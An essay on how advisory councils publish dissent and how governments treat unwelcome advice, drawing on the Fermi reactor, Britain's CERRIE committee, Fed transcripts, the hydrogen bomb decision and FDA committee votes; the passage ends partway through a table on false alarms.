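Some American medical panels have issued reports with no place for dissent. *Should divided guideline panels publish minority views?* (2018) describes Daniel Musher, an infectious disease specialist who served on a working group of the federal vaccine committee. He strongly disagreed with its recommendation of a pneumonia vaccine for everyone aged 65 or over, but the guideline had no room for him to explain why. His reasons appeared in print more than 18 months later, when doctors had largely put the recommendation into practice. Five members of a panel on high blood pressure also had to publish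 their objections in a different journal from the guideline.

Opponents of printing dissents usually argue that they confuse readers and weaken the recommendation. Musher replied that readers are already confused because rival medical societies publish conflicting guidelines. That is true, but confusion is easier to tolerate in a guideline that thousands of doctors will interpret than in advice on whether to license one reactor.

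### Who has a right to dissent in print

The rules differ mainly in whether dissenters have a right to space in the report or need their colleagues to agree to include their views. The new scientific panels on AI face the same choice.

| Body | How it settles its text | Where dissent can appear |
|---|---|---|
| European Food Safety Authority's scientific panels | Majority | In the published opinion, because EU law requires the authority to include minority opinions |
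| German Council of Economic Experts | At least three of five members | In the report, where federal law lets a minority set out its view |
| Swedish commissions of inquiry | Often by majority vote | In the report, from commissioners and from the specialists who assist them |
| US National Academies | Normally consensus | In a statement attached to the report |
| US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Majority | In comments that members add to the committee's letter |
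| US Preventive Services Task Force | Two-thirds, and at least ten votes | Rarely in the recommendation itself |

Dissenters are best protected where a law guarantees them space in the report, as in the first two rows, because their colleagues can't make them soften their views as a condition of publication.

Even where members can dissent, they may not do so often. The Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, has 16 members and needs only two-thirds of them to approve a statement. Yet a doctor who attended its meetings for four years could not remember a statement passing by less than 14 to 2, and most passed unanimously. Members apparently felt that a closer vote meant they were looking at the evidence the wrong way.

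Published dissents also undercount private ones. Meade (2005) compared what members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said in meetings with how they voted, and found that they voiced disagreement much more often than they officially dissented. She cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s that found a similar gap, with a dissent rate of 40 percent in private conference votes and 9 percent in announced decisions. On the Bank of England's equivalent committee, official dissent was more common than at the Fed, averaging 17 percent over several years from mid-1998. Economists in London and Washington presumably disagree about equally often, so custom must account for some of the difference.

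### The Fermi reactor

A council's warning can also stay hidden when its members agree, if the agency they advise controls publication. In the mid-1950s, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build the Enrico Fermi plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. The plant was to have a sodium-cooled fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and it would be much larger than any built before.

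The companies needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to a history reprinted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997), the AEC was mainly responsible until 1975 for protecting the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear energy. It was also supposed to promote nuclear power. Its outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards first wrote to it about the plant in July 1955. Their later *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) connects that letter with the "novel character" of the installation.

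In November 1955, a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho partly melted during a test. In June 1956, the committee wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the Fermi reactor could run at its proposed site without endangering the public. It did not conclude that the reactor was unsafe.

The AEC withheld the letter. One of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the committee's doubts, but the agency issued the construction permit in August.

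The AEC had a respectable defence. The permit allowed the companies to build the plant, but they would have to prove it was safe before they got a licence to operate it. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC by seven votes to two. The dissenting justices worried that the agency would find it very hard to refuse the licence once a company had spent millions on a reactor. That seems right, and it is why the letter mattered most in 1956, before construction began.

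Keeping the letter secret is much harder to defend. The AEC could have published it alongside its own reasons for going ahead. Instead, the people of Michigan had to depend on a commissioner willing to embarrass his colleagues by disclosing it.

Congress responded in 1957 with a law that gave the committee a statutory basis and required it to review applications for power reactors and large test reactors. The law also required the committee's reports to be public, except where they contained classified information. The committee's report on a test reactor for the *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), dated 5 November, cites the amended act. The report went to Lewis Strauss, who had also chaired the AEC when it withheld the Fermi letter.

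The law still let the AEC reject the committee's advice, but the AEC now had to do so in public. The law did less for a lone dissenter, because it required the committee to publish its conclusions but not all of its members' arguments.

By the time the Fermi plant was ready, the committee had changed its mind. In October 1962 it reviewed an application to run the reactor at up to one megawatt of heat, a small fraction of its intended power. The committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) records that it had approved the plant's operation. On 5 October 1966 some of the fuel melted after a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Nobody was hurt and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

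The accident only partly supports the committee's 1956 warning, though people sometimes treat it as proof that the committee was right. It showed that the fuel could melt in a way the operators had not prepared for. But the committee's letter had not predicted a loose plate, and the plate was a late addition to the design, meant to make a meltdown less dangerous. The committee was more worried about harm to the public, which didn't happen. The lack of harm is only mildly reassuring, because if one such accident in ten led to a serious release, the other nine would still end the way this one did.

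According to the letter, nobody knew enough in 1956 to vouch for the site. This was correct regardless of what happened ten years later, and the committee's approval in the 1960s doesn't contradict it, because more information was available by then.

Publishing the committee's letters also didn't make everything else public. In 1979 Weston Vivian of the University of Michigan asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, for an insiders' account of the accident. Felton (1979), the official who replied, searched the old AEC records and enclosed a report and several other documents he had found. The documents may simply have been sitting in a file, but he sent them nearly 13 years after the accident.

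In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reduce the safeguards committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus its licensing reviews on new or otherwise notable issues. This has some merit, because the committee has already seen many similar reactors, and a full review of each takes time that its members could spend on unfamiliar designs. But someone must decide in advance which issues deserve the committee's attention. The Fermi plant would surely have counted as new, yet the plate at the bottom of its vessel might not have been selected for review.

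### Britain's committee on internal radiation

In 2001, Michael Meacher, Britain's environment minister, appointed dissenters to a council to try to ensure that it would hear their views. The council's subject was internal emitters, radioactive substances that people swallow or breathe in. Scientists estimated the danger mostly from cancers among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, who had received a brief, intense dose from outside the body. Meacher doubted that those cancers were a good guide to the effects of small amounts lodged inside the body for years.

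His new body was the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE). Its twelve members included scientists from universities and the National Radiological Protection Board, an employee of British Nuclear Fuels, and Pete Roche of Greenpeace. Two others, Richard Bramhall of the Low Level Radiation Campaign and Chris Busby of the environmental research group Green Audit, thought official estimates were wildly wrong. Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, lists 16 meetings between December 2001 and June 2004.

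CERRIE reported to a standing council, the Committee on Medical Aspects of Radiation in the Environment (COMARE). According to COMARE's *Ninth Report* (2004), Meacher and COMARE's chairman asked CERRIE's members to set out their views, try to agree, and explain very clearly why they still disagreed on any point.

Bramhall and Busby believed that the standard models underestimated the risk from man-made fission products, the radioactive leftovers of splitting atoms, by a factor of 100 to 500. If so, discharges from nuclear plants could explain clusters of childhood leukaemia such as the one in Seascale, near the Sellafield nuclear site. One of their arguments was Busby's "second event theory". An atom of strontium-90 decays into yttrium-90, which soon decays as well. Busby proposed that the first decay leaves a cell unusually sensitive to radiation, so a second decay soon afterwards is far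 more likely to cause a harmful mutation.

The other members thought the evidence substantially contradicted the theory. They found errors in the calculations and a biological problem with a version involving tiny radioactive particles. To create the conditions for a second hit, a particle would have to give nearby cells a dose large enough to kill them, and dead cells can't become cancerous. CERRIE also commissioned an outside review from Barrie Lambert, a radiation expert at a London hospital, who could not rule the effect out completely but thought most of the evidence was against it.

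COMARE then asked two scientists to check the size of the claim against people with much higher exposures. They studied plutonium workers at Sellafield and at the Mayak plant in the former Soviet Union, and villagers on the Techa River, which Mayak had polluted. If internal radiation were hundreds of times more dangerous than the models assumed, these groups should have had far more cancer per unit of dose than the bomb survivors. For leukaemia, the best estimates ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 times the survivors' risk, and the highest upper limit was 14.3 times. For solid cancers, the highest upper limit was 3.5 times.

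One weakness of these figures is that the researchers often could not separate internal doses from external ones. COMARE still thought the Mayak and Techa data were good enough to rule out a factor of several hundred. Britain's Health Protection Agency later complained more broadly that groups making such claims used data selectively (HPA).

The majority agreed that for some substances the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, in either direction. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that almost half the members thought new findings in radiation biology had immediate implications for safety standards. One member, by contrast, thought very low doses were harmless or possibly beneficial.

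### The fight over the minority report

Bramhall and Busby asked to include a dissenting statement in the committee's report, and the other members agreed. The members then negotiated the wording for three months. By the end, according to Nuclear Engineering International, members were shouting at each other and the two dissenters were insisting that the committee accept their latest draft or nothing.

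Lawyers at the environment department then wrote to all twelve members. Gould and Leake (2004) reported in *Government gags experts over nuclear plant risks* that the lawyers warned members they could be sued for defamation if they included the statement. The committee left it out and gave three reasons in its report: the drafts did not adequately identify why the two disagreed, scientists had a professional duty not to help publish factual errors, and some members feared making their employers legally liable.

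The dissenters published their own report on 7 September 2004, six weeks before the official one. Meacher, who had left the government the year before, wrote a foreword to the *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* by Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman. He complained that the official report failed to explain why members still disagreed. He asked, for example, why it gave only one side of the argument over whether infant leukaemia had risen across Europe after the Chernobyl accident. The Low Level Radiation Campaign's *Minority Report of CERRIE* blamed "last minute intimidation by Government lawyers".

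They had some support from people with more moderate views. Marion Hill, a radiation safety scientist on the secretariat who did not belong to the green lobby, had resigned in February. She accused chairman Dudley Goodhead and a colleague on the secretariat of biasing the process against the two.

The other side gave a different account. COMARE wrote that Bramhall and Busby had agreed to the main report and then produced a long dissent, when under the rules they should have added their reasons point by point. A committee member told Gould and Leake that the members could not put their names to a factually wrong report, "so it was referred to the lawyers". On that account, the committee itself sought the legal advice. Roche, who as a Greenpeace consultant had no obvious motive to protect the nuclear industry, also defended the official report. In Woolf (2004), *Cover-up claim over report on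 nuclear power dangers*, he said it represented all views fairly and criticised Meacher for listening to only two members.

The dissenters were probably wrong about radiation, but their complaint about the report had some merit. The report mentions their views repeatedly, in sentences that begin "two members", but the majority approved those sentences and the dissenters later disowned them. Even COMARE's chairman, who had attended every meeting and had little patience with the two, conceded that the report did not always make clear why members had failed to agree, which was one of the few things Meacher had specifically asked for.

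The legal worry had some basis, because in English law a person can be sued for publishing somebody else's libel. It was a reason to cut the defamatory passages, but a poor reason to leave out the whole statement. The statement reached the public anyway, and its omission let the dissenters complain of censorship, an easier complaint to explain than one about strontium, before anyone could read the official report.

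COMARE concluded that setting up CERRIE had not been the ideal way to get either a range of views or a consensus. It preferred an earlier exercise on radiation doses for the Food Standards Agency, which had also brought together the nuclear industry and environmental groups. Participants in that exercise only had to make clear where they disagreed and what further work might settle the disagreements, while CERRIE's members were also supposed to reach a common position. One success and one failure don't prove much, particularly as the people were different, but it is easier for people to describe an opposing view fairly when they aren't being asked to adopt it.

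### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Publishing disagreement may also make people less willing to disagree. The best evidence comes from a natural experiment that began by accident in 1993 at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates rather than advising on them.

The Federal Reserve's policy committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had been transcribing the tapes first and keeping the transcripts. Under pressure from politicians, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and, soon afterwards, to publish future ones after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

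Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modeled how members who care about their careers decide whether to voice dissent in public or in private. They tested the model on a dataset of the committee's deliberations and found evidence that publication had made members more reluctant to dissent.

A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable because the economy changed too. If the right interest rate was easier to see after 1993, members would have disagreed less anyway. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing members with each other. Publication should affect newcomers more than people with long records, because newcomers have more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions, while a change in the economy affects everybody at the same meeting.

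Software counted the words, questions and numbers in the transcripts and sorted the text by topic. After the change, members on average made about 16 percent fewer statements in the discussion of interest rates and asked 29 percent fewer questions, though they spoke at greater length and used 45 percent more numbers. The meetings had become more scripted, but the average amount of dissenting language did not change significantly.

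Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, the newcomers cut back more sharply on statements and questions, kept to a narrower range of topics, and became slightly more likely (about 3.5 percent) to go along with Greenspan's proposals.

Publication also had a benefit. In the earlier part of each meeting, when members present their views of the economy, newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics, presumably because they had prepared better. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, then took up more of those topics. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. But they measured whose topics spread, not whether the committee chose better interest rates.

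Later history suggests that publication is only one of several influences on dissent. Lacker (2024) notes that dissents by the Fed's Washington governors virtually disappeared in the late 1990s. Dissents by the presidents of its regional banks also fell, but became frequent again during and after the 2007 to 2009 recession, under the same publication policy. Members may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the public. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) found that members who dissented at meetings between 1966 and 1990 had markedly less influence on policy at later meetings, which would discourage dissent among members who wanted to influence future decisions.

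The Fed studies give advisory councils a reason to be careful with verbatim transcripts. Greenspan had warned Congress that publishing them would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", and members can move the real argument to a phone call before the meeting. An engineer new to a reactor council might well hesitate to ask a basic question about the cooling system if her name will appear next to it.

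Unlike a record of a council's discussions, a minority opinion is written by members who have had time to check their figures and who choose to publish it. The Fed studies don't show that publishing one makes other members more timid. A council could keep its discussions private and still print a signed dissent with its report, as the National Academies do.

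## What governments do with advice they did not want

A government that receives an unwelcome warning can accept it, reject it with reasons, ignore it, or seek a second opinion. It can also keep the advice secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did with the Fermi reactor letter. It can dismiss individual council members or, more drastically, abolish the council.

Most of these responses can be legitimate. A government may reasonably seek a second opinion when a council has strayed beyond its expertise, withhold a report that contains real secrets, or close a council that has outlived its purpose. Ignoring a serious warning is harder to defend, but it is also the easiest response because nobody has to put their name to a reason.

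### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about three years sooner than the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had assumed. Several physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, then pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, the "Super". It would get most of its energy by fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, so the makers of a working bomb could increase the explosion almost without limit by adding more.

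The AEC put the matter to its General Advisory Committee, a standing council chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the AEC asked whether the country should concentrate on atomic bombs or pursue a Super, which would compete with them for scarce materials, whether the country would ever use a Super, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs.

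Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. They heard from a diplomat, two physicists and several military leaders. General Omar Bradley, one of the military leaders, thought the weapon's chief value would be "psychological". The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

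The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. Even so, none of the eight members present was willing to endorse developing it with high priority, and all agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort.

The committee members differed over what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, signed an annex that said "a super bomb should never be produced". They feared that it might become a weapon of genocide and that the radioactivity from even a few explosions might have global effects. They argued that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built and used a super bomb, and that the United States could set an example by holding back.

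The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", which is harsher than anything in the majority's text. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and they expected to be able to detect a Soviet test without inspectors. But their own renunciation depended on the Soviet answer, whereas the other six would have given up the bomb whatever the Soviets did.

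Their opinion was a minority one, but the whole council shared the fear behind their warning. The council itself would soon be in the minority, with the government opposed to it.

The committee's unanimity was also recent. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and on the Saturday of the meeting Fermi and Rabi still favoured going ahead. Conant opposed the bomb on moral grounds from the start. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, thought the committee might well have supported it had Conant not been there, and Oppenheimer later suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake. The surviving accounts are consistent with Conant having either persuaded his colleagues or simply outlasted them. The committee had backed slower work on the Super since 1947, and its report did not explain why it had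 changed its mind.

### The case for overruling the council

The AEC's five commissioners split three to two against developing the bomb and sent President Truman both sides' views in November, in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (Lilienthal, 1949). Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, argued that renouncing the weapon would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Like Fermi and Rabi's plan, theirs made the Soviet answer decisive, so a compromise between them would have been much easier to find than one with the six people who had written "never".

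Other critics attacked the moral argument. Senator Brien McMahon saw no ethical difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reportedly asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

Lee DuBridge, a physicist who had signed the majority annex, answered with a calculation. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. No realistic target was that large, and he reckoned thirty atomic bombs could do the same job. Building one Super would use material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two to three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

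DuBridge's factor of 100 is not far from McMahon's 143, so the two men roughly agreed about the physics. They disagreed about whether a modest saving outweighed the political and moral drawbacks, a question on which a physicist had no more authority than a senator.

Truman sought a second opinion from a committee of three: Lilienthal, Acheson and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied to the council's military arguments in January, saying that they did not intend to destroy large cities for their own sake, that the cost was manageable, and that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon. Truman thought their paper "made a lot of sense". On 31 January 1950 his three advisers recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting.

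In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), Truman cited his responsibility to see that the country could defend itself, and said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not mention the council's objections. He also ordered officials to release nothing more without his approval, and the AEC soon barred even its outside consultants from discussing unclassified technical points. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that it was "like a funeral party" when he told the council of the decision. The government kept most of the council's report secret until 1974.

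Truman had a respectable case for overruling the council. Its members knew far more than he did about whether the bomb would work, but no more than Acheson about what Stalin would do, and their advice depended on both. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York still judged that the council had been basically right.

The secrecy is harder to justify. The commissioners had unanimously told Truman that general discussion would reveal no secrets, because the principles were already so well known. Some scientists on both sides of the debate did fear that a public argument would spur the Soviets on. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 percent in favour of the bomb and 18 percent against, but about half preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something close to this, though hardly anyone outside the government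 could have known it.

Oppenheimer's advice also hurt him later. At his security hearing in 1954, a lawyer asked whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme, and he had to answer, "No. It opposed the program," according to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The AEC revoked his security clearance. The hearing covered other matters too, but any scientist deciding whether to sign a dissent could conclude that it might later be used against them.

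### The supersonic airliner

Twenty years later, the White House tried to keep another report secret, but its main author spoke out anyway. In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews of a government-funded project to build a supersonic airliner, one by officials and the other by a panel of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written a few years after the dispute, describes both reviews as highly unfavourable. Garwin's panel recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support.

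Nixon announced in September that he would go ahead with the supersonic transport because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. In 1963 President Kennedy had named three problems that might justify stopping the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and too much disturbance from sonic booms. By 1969 the aircraft had all three. Its design weight had more than doubled, and its expected boom while accelerating was 3.5 pounds per square foot, above the planned limit of 2.

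Most of the objections concerned noise and money. The only one about catastrophe was a worry that exhaust from a large fleet might damage the ozone layer. Many people dismissed this as a scare story until Russell Train, a senior environmental official, raised it before Congress in May 1970.

Lee DuBridge, who had done the hydrogen bomb arithmetic, was now President Nixon's science adviser. In March 1969 he wrote that it seemed best to avoid the airliner's "serious environmental and nuisance problems". DuBridge, who told a congressman "I am a soldier", wrote a year later, after Nixon's decision, that he shared the president's faith in American industry to solve them.

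DuBridge refused to release Garwin's report, but he had mentioned it in public, and congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. Garwin told them that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at the airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The Senate voted against the funding in December 1970, and Congress ended the project the next year. *The Supersonic Transport* attributes this mainly to a tight budget and other priorities, but argues that expert testimony settled the matter.

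Meanwhile, two citizens had sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The trial judge dismissed the suit, ruling that the report belonged to the president. On 13 April 1971 an appeals court reversed him in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr.* (Bazelon, 1971). The court held that DuBridge's former office was an agency and that the report was one of its records. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether any exemption applied, rather than ordering publication. The report stayed secret until long after the debate ended.

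The court drew a useful line by reading the Act to let the government withhold advice and recommendations, but generally not the factual findings behind them. On that reading, an official could withhold a panel's opinion that a project should stop, but would generally still have to publish the panel's noise figures. Judge Wilkey, who agreed with the result, defended some secrecy because officials might not get frank advice if everyone could read it. The Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts partly supports that worry, but the worry applies less to a report that experts write as a group and sign, and even less to measurements.

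### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

In the autumn of 1972, the President's Science Advisory Committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president and learned that he was getting rid of it. Luis Alvarez said "We've been fired" as he left the room, according to Guy Stever's memoir chapter *Tumult* (2002). Alvarez did not habitually oppose government weapons projects, and in 1949 he was among the physicists who lobbied hardest for the hydrogen bomb.

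The White House announced on 26 January 1973 that it was abolishing the Office of Science and Technology and the post of science adviser, and that the committee would disband. According to the American Institute of Physics in *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973), the official explanation was that the office had been so successful that the agencies could now manage their own research. The Federation of American Scientists, a lobbying group, thought the committee was being punished for "calling the shots as they see them".

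The second explanation has some merit. Past and present members had publicly opposed Nixon's missile defence system as well as the airliner. A president can reasonably object when confidential advisers campaign against his decisions, even if they say they are speaking as private citizens.

But Stever, who headed the National Science Foundation and inherited many of the abolished office's duties, thought it too simple to blame the missile dispute alone. The committee had built its reputation on defence work, much of which the National Security Council's staff had taken over since the Kennedy years. Its newer subjects, such as pollution and food, had less clear-cut answers. The Vietnam War had further damaged relations. Congress had 60 days to object to the reorganisation and did not.

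Whatever the motive, abolishing the committee removed a source of warnings on every subject, including those on which Nixon had no quarrel with it. Stever told the president's aides that the government still needed something like it, and they replied that this would not happen. Decades later, by Garwin's account, the George W. Bush administration also dismissed the entire State Department arms control board that he chaired (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*).

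### How often the drug regulator disagrees with its committees

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how governments usually treat advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a better sample because its advisory committees vote in public and the agency then decides the same question.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88 percent of the agency's actions matched the advisory committee's vote. An earlier study of 376 votes from 2008 to 2015 found that 78 percent matched. Its lead author, Audrey Zhang, told BioWorld that people had often told her the figure was "more than 90%".

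The studies differ on whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious. In the earlier one, the agency was more often stricter than its advisers, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But Daval and colleagues found that, in their period, the FDA approved drugs after a negative vote more often than it turned them down after a positive one. The samples cover different years and decisions, so both may be right.

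The FDA approves only about one new drug a year against its advisory committee's advice. The best known is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that it approved in 2021 although ten of eleven committee members thought the data did not show that it worked well enough. Several members resigned after the approval.

The FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, or 43 percent, up from 16 percent from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven votes are too few to show a clear break from the earlier rate. If the true rate were still 16 percent, chance alone would produce three or more disagreements in seven votes about 9 percent of the time.

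The agency also consults its committees much less often, with consultations falling from 55 to 6 percent of new drug approvals. An agreement rate covers only the questions the agency chose to ask. If officials stopped asking whenever they expected an awkward answer, agreement would rise even though they respected the committees less. If they asked only about the hardest cases, agreement would probably fall. *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022) adds that the FDA does not always word its voting questions clearly or consistently, which makes some votes hard to compare with its decisions.

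### What an agreement rate can mean

The 88 percent agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because some agreement would occur by chance. If a committee favoured three drugs in four and the agency independently approved three in four, they would still agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The agreement beyond chance could arise in at least three ways. The committee may persuade the agency, the agency may steer the committee, or both may read the same trial results and reach the same answer. These invented figures for 100 decisions all end at 88:

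| What happens | Agree before the meeting | Agency changes its mind | Committee changes its mind | Agree at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee persuades | 60 | 28 | 0 | 88 |
| The committee ratifies | 60 | 0 | 28 | 88 |
| Both read the evidence alike | 88 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

Only the middle columns separate the cases, and a study that compares votes with decisions can't fill them in. Researchers would need both sides' positions from before the meeting. The responsible officials and the committee members could each privately write down and seal the decision they would make that day. If the officials then moved towards the committee much more often than the committee moved towards them, the advice would probably be having some influence. The method isn't perfect, because new evidence at the meeting could shift both sides at once. The agency could also choose at random which borderline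 applications go to a committee, and compare its decisions on those with its decisions on the other borderline applications.

Historians occasionally find, by luck, letters that show how advisers reached their positions. DuBridge's two letters show him moving towards the president's position, and Oppenheimer's letter of October 1949 shows that he joined the opposition only at the last moment. According to Galison and Bernstein, Truman was inclined to build the hydrogen bomb well before his three advisers reported, which suggests that the council never had much chance of changing his mind.

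### Duties to reply

A legal duty to reply makes it harder for a government to ignore its advisers quietly. The American duty covers only public reports by presidential committees. Even if it had existed then, it would have done little for the hydrogen bomb council or Garwin's panel, because the government kept both reports secret. It also allows a year for the reply, which is a long time given that Truman decided three months after the council reported.

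*FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, cites a survey of over 400 FDA committee members by the consultancy 3D Communications. In it, 94 percent agreed that the agency should develop a way to explain decisions that go against their advice. The survey doesn't show whether having to explain would change any decisions.

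The same article describes a case in which explaining a decision did little to quiet its critics. The FDA's leaders approved the drug Elevidys over objections from their own scientists, and several organisations complained. The agency's chief scientist replied, citing a full review of the data, the nature of the disease and the shortage of other treatments. This was only one dispute, and it involved staff instead of a committee. Judging the reply by the critics' reaction is also slightly unfair, since a reply can be useful without satisfying the people who asked for it.

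A better test is whether an outsider can tell from the reply which part of the advice the government rejected. Truman's public statement would fail this test, although it would satisfy a law that required him only to say what he intended to do. The Joint Chiefs came much closer in their secret paper by answering the council's claims about targets, cost and morality. Publishing an edited version would have shown the public that the dispute was largely about the Soviet Union rather than whether the bomb would work.

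A stricter duty might, however, lead governments to ask for less advice. It would apply only when a government had asked for advice, and the FDA's figures show how far an agency can cut back on asking.

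## How often minority warnings prove right

After a disaster, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it and often find someone, but nobody has a reason to search when nothing happens. Very few people today would be interested in the tsunami warnings at Fukushima if the tsunami had never come.

Suppose dissenting council members issue 200 grave warnings and six come true, while two other disasters happen that nobody predicted. Only 3 percent of the warnings came true, and a minister needs that figure to judge a new one. An investigator who starts from the eight disasters will find that experts had warned of six, or 75 percent, and may wrongly conclude that dissenters are usually right.

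Much of the writing on warnings starts from disasters. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, co-wrote a book about experts who foresaw catastrophes. In *Cultivating Cassandras* he argues that the people giving such warnings today are "very likely to be right", but past successes alone can't establish that. Studies of intelligence work have a similar bias. CIA's *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) cites a complaint by the scholars Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph that intelligence case studies focus mainly on failures.

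*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared two forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes scattered around zero. The best possible forecaster missed by 0.64 on average. An "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the same forecasts missed by 2.51. But on the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist missed by 1.16 and the best forecaster by 1.35. Anyone who compared the two only after extreme events would trust the forecaster who was worse overall.

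This gives forecasters a motive to exaggerate. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, if people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters who overstate the danger face no penalty when the disaster doesn't come and get credit when it does. Staying calm can be much riskier for them. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and a court later sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. A higher court acquitted the scientists in 2015, but an adviser who followed the case might still decide that sounding worried was safer.

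Some warnings also get too little credit because people acted on them. If an operator moves its generators uphill because a council member warned of flooding, and a flood then does no damage, hardly anyone will count her warning as correct.

It is unclear what it means for a warning to be right. A member who puts the chance of a meltdown within a decade at 10 percent thinks there will probably be none, so a decade without one doesn't prove her wrong. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping forecasts by what happened creates a bias, which disappears if researchers group them by what the forecaster predicted. Researchers could then check whether about a tenth of the 10 percent warnings came true. For rarer catastrophes, there may never be enough cases for this check. If 100 independent warnings each correctly described a 1 percent risk, there would be a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that none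 of the disasters happened.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge officials who ignored a warning. In an experiment reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people who learned how an event had turned out thought that outcome had been more likely all along. In *Determining Liability in Hindsight*, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify more precautions, but most of those judging after a flood called the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

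### Attempts at a fairer count

In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a volume on warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors also asked industry for examples of needless precautions, but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

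Only four cases met both conditions for a false alarm: a government had acted to reduce the risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected danger didn't exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
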